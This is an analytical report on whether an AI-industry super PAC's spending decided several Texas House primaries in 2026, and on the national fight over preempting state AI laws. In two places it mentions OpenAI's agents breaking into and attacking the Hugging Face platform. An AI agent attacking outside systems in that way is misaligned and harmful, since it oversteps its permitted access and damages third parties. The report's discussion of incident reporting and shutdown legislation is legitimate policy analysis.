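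Other endorsers' records have the same problem. Brookings found that candidates with Trump's endorsement won 96.5 percent of their primaries in 2022. Some of them won because of Trump, but many would have won anyway. Club for Growth reports that 77.3 percent of the candidates its PAC endorsed in 2024 won their races. Its rate may be lower than Trump's because it takes on harder races, not because its support helps candidates less.

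A better test would compare similar candidates with and without American Mission's help. Three Texas Republicans who won their primaries without help from an AI super PAC allow rough comparisons. In two South Texas seats held by Democrats, Trump's preferred candidates won outright on 3 March, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Jon Bonck, in the Houston area, took just under 47 percent in March and won his runoff easily after several Republican leaders endorsed him.

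These cases suggest that a front-runner with the party's support usually won without American Mission. But there are only three of them, and none closely matches Gober's race. Bonck's is perhaps the most useful comparison, because he fell about three points short of a majority. Gober could also have fallen short without American Mission's ads.

### What else was helping Gober

Several things happened in the 10th District at about the same time as the ads.

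| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 December 2025 | Deadline for candidates to enter the primary |
| 10 December | American Mission's first ad for Gober comes out |
| December, no later than the 23rd | Trump endorses Gober |
| 23 December | Club for Growth endorses Gober |
| 12 January 2026 | Michael McCaul, the retiring member, endorses Gober |
| 20 and 21 January | American Mission pays for another $504,025 of ads and text messages |
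| 17 to 27 February | Early voting |
| 3 March | Primary day |

Trump's endorsement of Gober is the most obvious rival explanation. It came so close to the first ad that their effects are nearly impossible to separate, and the January ads came after it. The ads and the endorsement may also have strengthened each other. An ad calling Gober a "Trump conservative" is more believable once Trump has endorsed him, and an endorsement helps more when voters hear about it. If so, there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them.

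The other endorsements, including those of the Speaker of the House and the governor, probably mattered less individually, but together they showed Republican voters that the party had chosen Gober. He was well placed to win them without American Mission's help. Dayen (2026), in *Elon Musk's Lawyer Seeks Seat in Congress*, notes that Gober had represented dozens of Republican candidates, and the head of Club for Growth's PAC cited his legal work, including on redistricting, when endorsing him.

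Gober also lent his campaign more than $1.6 million, which was over two-thirds of the roughly $2.27 million it had taken in by 28 April and more than twice what American Mission reported spending on him. It isn't clear how much of the loan arrived before the January ads. But a candidate who can lend himself this much might have bought ads to replace some of American Mission's if the group had stayed out of the race. The super PAC's effect on the race could therefore be smaller than the cost of its ads suggests.

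Ten Republicans were on the ballot, and nine of them split the vote against Gober. That made it easier for him to finish first but not to win a majority, which required more votes than all nine opponents combined. The extra candidates probably took a few votes from him. The ad can't have scared off challengers, because the deadline for entering had passed two days before it appeared.

### How close Gober came to a runoff

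Gober got 38,541 of the 75,204 votes and needed at least 37,603 to win without a runoff. If 939 of his voters had chosen someone else, he would have had exactly half, and Texas would have held a runoff. That is one in 41 of his voters, or 1.25 percent of everyone who voted. With Ballotpedia's earlier count from mid-March, which has slightly fewer votes, the number is 937.

The calculation changes if the ads worked by bringing people to the polls. A Gober voter who stays home lowers both his total and the number he needs for a majority. For him to miss a majority, 1,878 of his voters, about one in 21, would have had to stay home.

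So the ads could have spared Gober a runoff by winning over 939 people who would otherwise have voted for an opponent, by turning out 1,878 supporters who would not have voted, or by some mixture of the two. American Mission spent $747,550, almost $10 for every vote cast in the race. The ads did not have to be very efficient to make the difference, since that budget allowed about $796 per converted voter or $398 per additional voter.

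### What research on advertising suggests

Political scientists have found that campaign advertising often does very little. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined the results of 49 field experiments in which campaigns contacted some voters and left similar ones alone. On average, the contact had no effect on which candidate people chose in a general election.

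This conclusion doesn't apply to Gober's race, which was a primary. Most people vote for their usual party in a general election, and an ad rarely changes that. But the candidates in a primary all belong to the same party, so voters need some other way to choose. Kalla and Broockman found fewer experiments on primaries and ballot measures, but those did show that campaigns could persuade people.

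*The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) covers general elections from 2000 to 2018. One of its methods was to compare neighbouring counties that saw different amounts of advertising because they were in different television markets. The study found that ads moved votes in every type of race, but much more in races for lower offices than for president. The ads worked mainly by changing people's minds, not by raising turnout. If the same was true in the 10th District, the lower threshold of 939 votes is the more relevant one.

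A later paper by Broockman and Kalla, *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small?* (2023), points in a similar direction. It found that in the 2020 presidential race, information about Joe Biden moved voters more than information about Trump, because they already knew a great deal about Trump. Few voters in the 10th District probably knew much about Gober, a lawyer who mostly worked for other politicians. Political advertising is close to its most effective when a candidate is unfamiliar and the primary is crowded.

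The main reason to doubt that the spending changed who won is that the effects of ads fade quickly. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel, Green and colleagues, 2011) describes the most relevant experiment, in which researchers persuaded Texas Governor Rick Perry's campaign to randomise when and how heavily it advertised in different television markets early in 2006. Daily polls showed that the heaviest advertising raised Perry's support by roughly five percentage points, but almost all of the gain disappeared within a couple of weeks.

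None of these studies measured a super PAC's ads in a ten-way House primary, so any estimate for Gober is rough. A reasonable range for the effect is from zero, the average in general elections, to five points, the peak in the Perry experiment. The table assumes that the ads didn't change turnout and, as the worst case for Gober, that every vote they won him would otherwise have gone to Ben Bius, who finished second.

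| Points the ads added to Gober's share | Votes | Gober's share without the ads | Runoff? | Gober's lead over Bius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 51.2% | No | 37.3 points |
| 1 | 752 | 50.2% | No | 35.3 points |
| 2 | 1,504 | 49.2% | Yes | 33.3 points |
| 3 | 2,256 | 48.2% | Yes | 31.3 points |
| 5 | 3,760 | 46.2% | Yes | 27.3 points |

The threshold of 1.25 points is in the lower part of the range, so it's plausible that American Mission saved Gober from a runoff. But the values in the range aren't equally likely, and much depends on when the ads ran. American Mission's last reported purchase for Gober was on 21 January, about a month before the middle of early voting. Suppose the ads had raised his support by five points in late January and then stopped. If half of the gain disappeared each week, only about 0.3 points would have remained four weeks later, too little to avoid a runoff.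 If it took two weeks for half to disappear, 1.25 points would have remained, about what he needed. If the ads were still running in late February, the full effect could have lasted until people voted.

The ads may also have lost Gober some support. Bius told voters that the "tech billionaires" intended to "buy this seat with their $110 million super PAC". He won only 14 percent, so this message didn't catch on widely. But in a race this close to the threshold, losing even a few hundred votes would have offset much of what the ads gained.

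### A runoff is not a defeat

Gober led Bius by 28,034 votes in March. Even the largest effect in the table would have left Gober 27 points ahead. To overtake Gober, Bius would have needed more than a third of Gober's voters to switch to him.

Runoffs can produce upsets, because fewer people vote and the eliminated candidates' supporters have to choose again. In the 2012 Texas primary for the US Senate, David Dewhurst led Ted Cruz by ten points in the first round and lost the runoff. But Gober's lead was more than three times as large as Dewhurst's, and he would have gone into a runoff with the support of Trump, the governor and the retiring member. Mealer led by less than five points in March and still won her runoff by a wide margin.

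A runoff would still have been expensive for Gober, with another 12 weeks of campaigning against a single opponent who wanted to talk about data centres and technology billionaires. American Mission might also have had to pay for more ads. Its earlier spending may therefore have given Gober an easier spring and perhaps fewer questions about AI, which is a benefit, but a much smaller one than a seat in Congress.

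### Steinmann, Yarbrough and Sell

The case that the spending changed the winner is weakest in Steinmann's primary. She received 11,266 more votes than half the total, so more than a quarter of her voters would have had to choose someone else to force a runoff. American Mission made its only purchase for her three days after early voting began. By then she had raised six times as much as her best-funded opponent, and she had the support of Trump, the governor and the retiring congressman, Morgan Luttrell.

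The purchases for Yarbrough came too late to explain why he finished first, but they might have encouraged his runoff opponent, Ryan Binkley, to withdraw. Binkley did so 13 days after them, and a trailing candidate may be more willing to give up when a rich super PAC backs the opponent. There is no evidence that this influenced Binkley, and he had good enough reasons to stop without it, since Yarbrough had nearly won a majority and had Trump's endorsement.

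Sell's runoff is the race that the money is most likely to have decided, because his opponent, Abraham Enriquez, could afford hardly any advertising. But Enriquez had the support of Governor Greg Abbott and Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick, who called him "the true America First conservative in this race", according to The Texas Tribune.

Sell's lead, however, would have been hard for Enriquez to overcome. Sell won about 40 percent of the vote in March and Enriquez less than half that, with the rest split among five other candidates. If everyone who voted in March had voted again in May, Enriquez would have needed at least three-quarters of the eliminated candidates' supporters to win. American Mission's ads decided the race only if Enriquez would have won that share without them.

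The spending could have changed who won, but it probably did not. The calculation assumes that turnout stayed the same, but turnout usually falls in runoffs. In the 9th District, the number of Republican votes dropped from 31,685 in March to 22,882 in May. Enriquez could have gained if Sell's supporters had stayed home while his own voted, and the ads and text messages may have helped prevent this. They probably increased Sell's margin and may have protected him against an upset.

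### The argument over win rates

American Mission can truthfully say that every candidate it supported in Texas won. Fairshake, the crypto super PAC that Leading the Future is modeled on, made a similar claim about its national record after the November election. A spokesman told an industry newsletter that its side had won 86 of the 93 races in which it spent money, or about 92 percent.

Molly White argues in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) that such figures are close to meaningless. She says the crypto super PACs give fairly small sums to many near-certain winners, partly to reward loyalty to the industry and partly to "pad" their win rates. By her count, Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million it spent supported the losing side.

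White makes a similar criticism of the two industries together. The morning after the election, she reported in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that the side with crypto or AI money had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by then. The super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those 12 races and $28.3 million on the winning side.

These totals are less informative about American Mission than they seem. More than $64 million of the losing money went to the crypto industry's failed attempt to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio out of the Senate. White also counts groups on both sides of the AI law debate, and one of the two Colorado wins was by a candidate the Public First network helped. Judging Leading the Future requires looking at its own races.

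### Leading the Future's national record

American Mission had a poor record in competitive November races. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) covers the closest contests and lists how much each network had spent.

| Candidate | Race | Spending by the Leading the Future network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darline Graham (R) | South Carolina, Senate | Most of $4.8m, shared with a pro-data-centre super PAC | Lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
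| Aaron Flint (R) | Montana, 1st District | $590,428 | Conceded, trailing 45.7% to 51.5% |
| Laurie Buckhout (R) | North Carolina, 1st District | $509,067, in the primary | Conceded, trailing 46.8% to 50.1% |
| Jared Moskowitz (D) | Florida, 25th District | $259,574 | Won, 51.5% to 46.4% |

In the Florida race, the two AI networks backed opposing candidates. The Public First network spent $857,426 on the Republican, Scott Singer, more than three times what Think Big spent on Moskowitz, but Singer lost.

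Competitive races were a small part of the network's work. By 26 October it had spent only $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million in the bank. Stan, citing *Wired*, says it ended up spending about $10 million, mostly in safe seats, and had just over $20 million left. Before the votes were counted, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

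Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". That judgement is one-sided, since most of the Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races lost. It also repeats an error in the industry's own claims, because a record of wins or losses proves little about the effect of ads. Democrats won control of Congress, and most of the candidates the AI networks supported in competitive races were Republicans, who might have lost by more without the help. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) also found that anger over data centres had shaped some important races. Andrews drew on that anger in South Carolina, where she called her opponent "Data Center Darline".

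The network's most expensive success was in a Democratic primary in Manhattan, where it spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who lost. The Public First network spent about $15 million supporting him, so the side with more money from AI super PACs also lost there. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

### Does White's criticism fit open primaries?

White's criticism fits American Mission's November spending in Texas very well. In the general election, the group spent money in the state only on Moran, the safest of its five candidates, although Gober and Steinmann won by single digits and could have used the help more. Still, not every candidate in a "safe" seat was certain to win. A Democrat won the 9th District by 15 points, although a Republican had looked likely to win there.

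The criticism is harder to apply to primaries. White counts a general election as competitive in *Election results* if forecasters rate it a toss-up or as leaning to one party. These ratings predict which party will win, not which Republican will win the nomination. The 10th District was solidly Republican whether Gober or Bius was the nominee, so its rating doesn't measure how risky it was to support Gober in December.

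No forecaster published comparable odds for the primary. When American Mission released its first ad, Gober had nine opponents, and Trump may not have endorsed him yet. He was a strong candidate, but backing him was riskier than it looks in hindsight. Sell's runoff also appeared competitive. By contrast, Steinmann was a heavy favourite by the time American Mission spent anything on her, and Yarbrough had already finished first. Of the four newcomers, White's description therefore fits Steinmann and Yarbrough well, and Gober and Sell only in part.

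Her own figures also suggest that technology money does better in primaries than in November. Crypto and AI groups spent $133.8 million in earlier primaries for 88 of the seats she tracks, and they got the result they wanted in 80. Only 72 percent of the money went to the winning side, because some of the losses were very expensive. In competitive primaries alone, crypto groups put $30.8 million of their $48.5 million, or 64 percent, behind winners. Fairshake lost three out of four competitive general elections.

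This could mean that ads work better when voters can't rely on party labels. It could also mean that the groups are better at spotting the front-runner in a primary, where Trump's endorsement and early fundraising are strong clues to who will win. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need a super PAC to withhold ads from some of its preferred candidates at random. Perry's campaign did something similar with Texas television markets in 2006, but American Mission has no obvious reason to agree to it.

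## Can the spending influence AI law?

American Mission's parent, Leading the Future, wants Congress to replace state AI rules with national ones. The five Texans American Mission supported are unlikely to achieve this soon. Democrats won control of Congress in November, so all five will be in the minority when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and the three main bills on advanced AI would leave stronger state laws in place. The spending could still influence AI law indirectly, by making members more willing to listen to the industry or more afraid to oppose it.

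### Two years of attempts to override state laws

In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into Trump's budget bill. The House passed it and Ted Cruz fought for a version of it in the Senate, but senators removed it by 99 votes to 1. That margin exaggerates the opposition, since Cruz himself voted to remove the ban after a compromise collapsed. The White House then tried to add the ban to a defence bill, but that failed too. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who has written one of the main AI bills in the House, recounts this second failure in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026).

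Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025, the day after the Gober ad came out. The order told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

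An executive order can't cancel a state law. The task force has to persuade a court that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute, and Congress has passed no general AI statute that a state law could conflict with. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, wrote within days that the president had no authority to "eliminate" state laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement under which existing federal rules would override parts of a law like Colorado's. EPIC replied that the agency had no such power either.

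Federal pressure may change state AI laws even without a court victory. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over Colorado's 2024 AI act, and the state replaced it before any court ruled. The new law relies mainly on notices, and EPIC said it dropped many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have sped up the change, but the legislature had postponed the original act before Trump signed his order.

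The network needs Congress for lasting preemption of state AI laws. In March 2026, the White House issued a framework urging Congress to override those that "impose undue burdens". Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that the network's nonprofit, Build American AI, had called on Congress to adopt this framework. That request is more specific than Leading the Future's talk of a national standard.

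| Date | Proposal | Effect on state AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Clause in the budget bill | A ten-year ban |
| March 2026 | White House framework | Congress would override laws that impose "undue burdens" |
| June 2026 | Draft by Trahan and Jay Obernolte | Congress would override laws on AI development for three years |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, from the same two members | States could not add duties for AI developers in three areas |
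| November 2026 | Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act | Stronger state laws would stand |
| December 2026 | SAFE AI Act and MONITOR Act | Stronger state laws would stand |

Obernolte is a California Republican, so the June draft had support from both parties. Even so, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) says the preemption would cover state laws related to AI development. Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) reports that the July bill took audits and transparency reports from this broader draft.

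The July version would have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers over risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The laws that the network's opponents want to protect mainly cover these subjects. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois also requires yearly independent safety audits.

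In November Trahan switched to "floor preemption", under which a federal law sets a minimum that states may exceed. If Congress required an audit every two years, for example, Illinois could keep its yearly audits, and the federal rule would apply in states with no audit rule. Companies would have a national standard, but some states could still require more of them.

Every proposal to Congress since the White House framework has been at least as favorable to state laws as the one before it, while Leading the Future was spending heavily on elections. That makes it hard to argue that the network has been getting what it wants. It doesn't prove the money had no effect, because Congress might have moved further in that direction without it. Other events were also pushing Congress that way, including the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

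None of the bills is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) notes that only the SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties, and its only Republican sponsor is Celeste Maloy of Utah. Obernolte has not formally signed on to the revised FRONTIER Act, although Trahan says they are still talking.

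### One national rule or many?

Supporters of preemption argue that differing state rules slow innovation and confuse companies that operate in more than one state. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise told CNBC in July that state laws were "hurting innovation". Supporters also argue that the differing rules are unfair to some states, because a company usually sells the same AI model everywhere and may follow the strictest state's rules nationwide. Texans would then live under rules that Californians wrote.

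Supporters of state authority answer that states can act faster than a gridlocked Congress and fit their laws to local needs. Trahan adds that California's law has been in force since January and many of the world's leading AI companies are still there. This is some evidence against the most dramatic warnings, but less than a year is a short time to judge by, and companies rarely move their headquarters over a reporting requirement.

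The patchwork argument is also weaker for advanced AI than it sounds, because the changes that weakened New York's RAISE Act also made it more like California's law. The argument would be stronger if more states copied Illinois and each required a different kind of audit.

Support for preempting state AI laws depends heavily on what Congress would put in their place. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, told CNBC that members of both parties disapproved of "preempting with nothing". Brad Carson, who leads Public First Action and opposes the network, accepts preemption if Washington passes a comprehensive law of its own.

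### Electing people who already agree

Political scientist Brian Roberts, who described the network's strategy as electing "kindred spirits", told The Texas Tribune that AI super PACs support candidates who already share their views instead of trying to change anyone's mind. If he is right, the spending doesn't change how a member votes, and it can influence AI law only by electing that member in place of someone who would vote differently.

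That condition is hard to meet in Texas. Ben Bius, who finished second to Gober, and Abraham Enriquez, who lost the runoff to Tom Sell, both wanted Texas to keep authority over AI. Jessica Steinmann and Jace Yarbrough aren't known to have differed from their main opponents on this, and Nathaniel Moran already held his seat. The spending could therefore have changed at most two of the House's 435 votes on preemption, and it probably didn't decide either race. If elected, Bius and Enriquez might also have voted for preemption anyway, because their party's leaders wanted it and almost every House Republican had already voted for a bill containing it.

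Roberts also warned that the effect on policy would depend on which party won the House and on the winners' committees, and that new members might have little say in what the next Congress adopts. Both warnings look sound after November. Even if all of a group's allies win, they can't bring a bill to the floor if the other party controls the schedule.

Leading the Future prepared for possible Democratic control by supporting Democrats too. By June, its three biggest beneficiaries were all Democrats, according to Common Dreams. One was Representative Ritchie Torres of New York, who had introduced a bill that critics considered too friendly to the industry. If Democrats are in charge, a few allies like Torres may be more useful to the network than five Texas Republicans.

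### Gratitude and access

Paul Jorgensen, who studies campaign finance at the University of Texas Rio Grande Valley, told the Tribune that AI money would "absolutely" influence what Congress decides. He said his own papers show that money can influence members of both parties, but he did not say how it would do so in this case. Members might pay more attention to a group's requests because they are grateful for its help or want it again.

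Research on ordinary campaign donations supports a cautious answer. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), by Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, reviewed dozens of studies of donations and votes in Congress. In about three-quarters of the results, donations had no statistically significant effect on votes or had one in the opposite direction from what donors would want. That pattern would be surprising if money regularly bought votes.

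In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Kalla and Broockman tested whether donors get more access to officials. An advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices to meet local supporters who had donated to campaigns. It told some offices, chosen at random, that these people were donors, and told the others only that they were constituents. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew they would be meeting donors.

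Neither study covers super PACs. A super PAC can spend far more than a donor can legally give, which might earn more gratitude, but the candidate doesn't control the money and may not like the ads. Still, Gober surely knows who paid for nearly half of his advertising. The most likely return on American Mission's $747,550 is that he will take the network's calls and hear its case before anyone else's. That could matter on the details of a bill, where a new member may have no firm opinion and few staff to help him form one.

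Tiffany Muller, president of End Citizens United, which campaigns against big money in politics, told the Tribune that AI super PACs were "expecting a return on that investment". She is probably right, but the donors may not get one. Greg Brockman's decision to stop giving suggests that at least one of them had second thoughts about the cost.

### Fear of becoming the next target

Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice, a liberal policy institute, thinks the money also affects members who never receive any. He told the Tribune that policymakers would probably listen to the industry because it had spent so much and would presumably spend more, and that they "may be afraid of making them angry". He also expects winners with anti-regulation views to support such policies, and says candidates usually notice who is spending on their behalf.

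The network's campaign against Alex Bores in New York, which cost more than $8.1 million, was the clearest attempt to create this fear. He lost in June, but some of the toughest AI bills so far have come since then. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast the companies' models gain new abilities.

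These sponsors evidently weren't deterred, but fear would mostly affect members who never sponsored anything, and nobody can count the bills they decided not to write. Irwin (2026), in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*, writes that most Republican politicians are reluctant to discuss the risks of AI because the industry is so close to Trump. That reluctance looks the same as fear of a super PAC, and a Republican in a safe seat has more reason to fear a primary challenger backed by Trump than a super PAC.

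The main evidence that the method can work comes from cryptocurrency. CNBC notes that after Fairshake spent heavily in 2024, Congress passed a major law on stablecoins, digital currencies meant to hold a steady value. Congress also made progress on a wider crypto bill. But Trump also supported the industry, so these results can't be credited to the election spending alone.

This method is also harder to use on AI than on stablecoins, because most voters had no strong opinion about stablecoins. Common Dreams cites polls in which 56 percent of people felt negatively about AI and opponents of data centres outnumbered supporters by 71 to 21. A member who disappoints a super PAC on an obscure subject risks attack ads and gains little, but on AI the member might gain votes by publicizing the dispute, as Bores tried to do. Several of the network's candidates also lost close races in November, which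 probably weakened the threat.

### Nathaniel Moran, the exception

Moran is the only one of the five with a record on AI in Congress, and that record is surprising for a candidate American Mission supported. Irwin calls him "arguably the most proactive Republican House member on AI safety and transparency". At the end of June 2026 he introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities and security breaches. About a month later, OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Irwin says Moran's bill is the only one that would have forced the company to reveal the attack.

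In July he co-sponsored the Kill Switch Act, which would require leading AI companies to keep the ability to shut down or slow their models. He has also co-sponsored three bills on export controls. In October he was hiring an adviser to work only on AI, apparently the first such job in any House member's personal office.

After the election, on 19 November, Moran helped launch the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, whose members plan to promote safety bills and arrange briefings after serious AI incidents. Representative George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026) lists 29 members, eight of them Republicans. Torres is one of them, as is Maloy, whom the rival network supported. Moran said in the announcement that "we don't have to choose between innovation and safety," but he did not mention state laws.

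American Mission almost certainly spent money on Moran even though his seat was safe. The network may have wanted the goodwill of a Republican whom others listen to on AI, or simply an easy win. It may also have found little to dislike, because Moran's bills would create federal duties and Leading the Future says it wants federal rules. A member of Congress can support incident reporting and still want Congress to override state laws.

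It is unclear whether American Mission's spending for Moran came before his bill. The spending probably came after 22 June, and the bill came at the end of that month. But Moran later co-sponsored the Kill Switch Act and founded the caucus, so if the network hoped its money would make him quieter about safety, it has not worked so far.

Moran's committees limit what he can do. He sits on Ways and Means, which writes tax law, on Ethics, and on the select committee on China, which can't send bills to the floor. The caucus can't send bills to the floor either. Moran told Irwin in October that he was looking at a bill from the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer that included parts of his own proposals. Jacobs and Beyer have since published a draft of the SAFE AI Act with Maloy, and Moran is not a named sponsor.

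### What the newcomers can do from the minority

Gober, Steinmann, Yarbrough and Sell have not yet voted in Congress. It is unclear which committees they will join and whether any of them has taken a position on state AI laws since winning. A seat on Energy and Commerce, which handles much of the House's technology legislation, would give one of them a real part in writing an AI bill, but new members rarely get a seat there. Sell's background in farm policy makes Agriculture a more natural choice for him.

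Even if the candidates American Mission backed joined a committee that handles AI bills, they would be outvoted. The majority party chairs the committees, decides which bills get a vote and hires most of the expert staff. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said in July that overriding state laws would be "the foundation of anything we do", but his party will lose control of the House schedule in January.

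The minority has more power to stop a law than to pass one. If Trump vetoed an AI bill and all 435 members voted, supporters would need 290 votes to override him, so 146 members, possibly including the five Texans, could block the bill. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will probably need some Republican support, and Republicans could ask for stronger preemption in return.

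Blocking bills would get the network only part of what it wants. It would spare AI companies new federal duties but leave the laws of California, New York and Illinois in force. Congress would have to act to override state laws, so people who want to protect them can accept deadlock. The loss of the House and Senate would therefore hurt Leading the Future more than its rivals.

It is also uncertain whether Trump would veto a safety bill, because his administration's approach has changed. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's approval system would in effect make the administration's current practice permanent. They also report that the White House's SI Force has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. A Republican who wants to follow Trump may therefore vote for more oversight than Leading the Future would like.

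### What would count as evidence of influence

If Gober votes for preemption in 2027, his vote will be almost no evidence that the $747,550 influenced him. Suppose that 95 percent of House Republicans would vote that way without the network's help, and that its money raised the figure to 100 percent among those it helped. A yes vote would then be only about 5 percent more likely with the money's influence than without it. Gober's vote would be even weaker evidence because he had business interests in data centres and military AI before he ran.

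A change of position would be stronger evidence of influence, especially if it went against a member's party or district. Moran is the best test case because he was already working on AI safety around the time the money arrived. If he dropped his incident reporting bill, or rewrote it to override stronger state laws, the network's support could plausibly be a reason, though party leaders and lobbyists would also be pressing him.

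Sponsorship reveals more than votes do, because members choose which bills to sponsor and face less pressure from party leaders when they do. It would be notable if Sell, who had no published position on AI before the runoff, became an early sponsor of a preemption bill. Researchers could also compare the four newcomers with Republicans who entered Congress from similar Texas districts without help from an AI super PAC. But with only four newcomers, they could rule out chance only if the difference were large.

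Some of the most valuable favours would leave no public record. A member can ask a colleague to soften a definition in a bill, or let the bill die by not turning up to support it. The network's meetings with the new members could show who had their attention, but House members don't have to publish their calendars.
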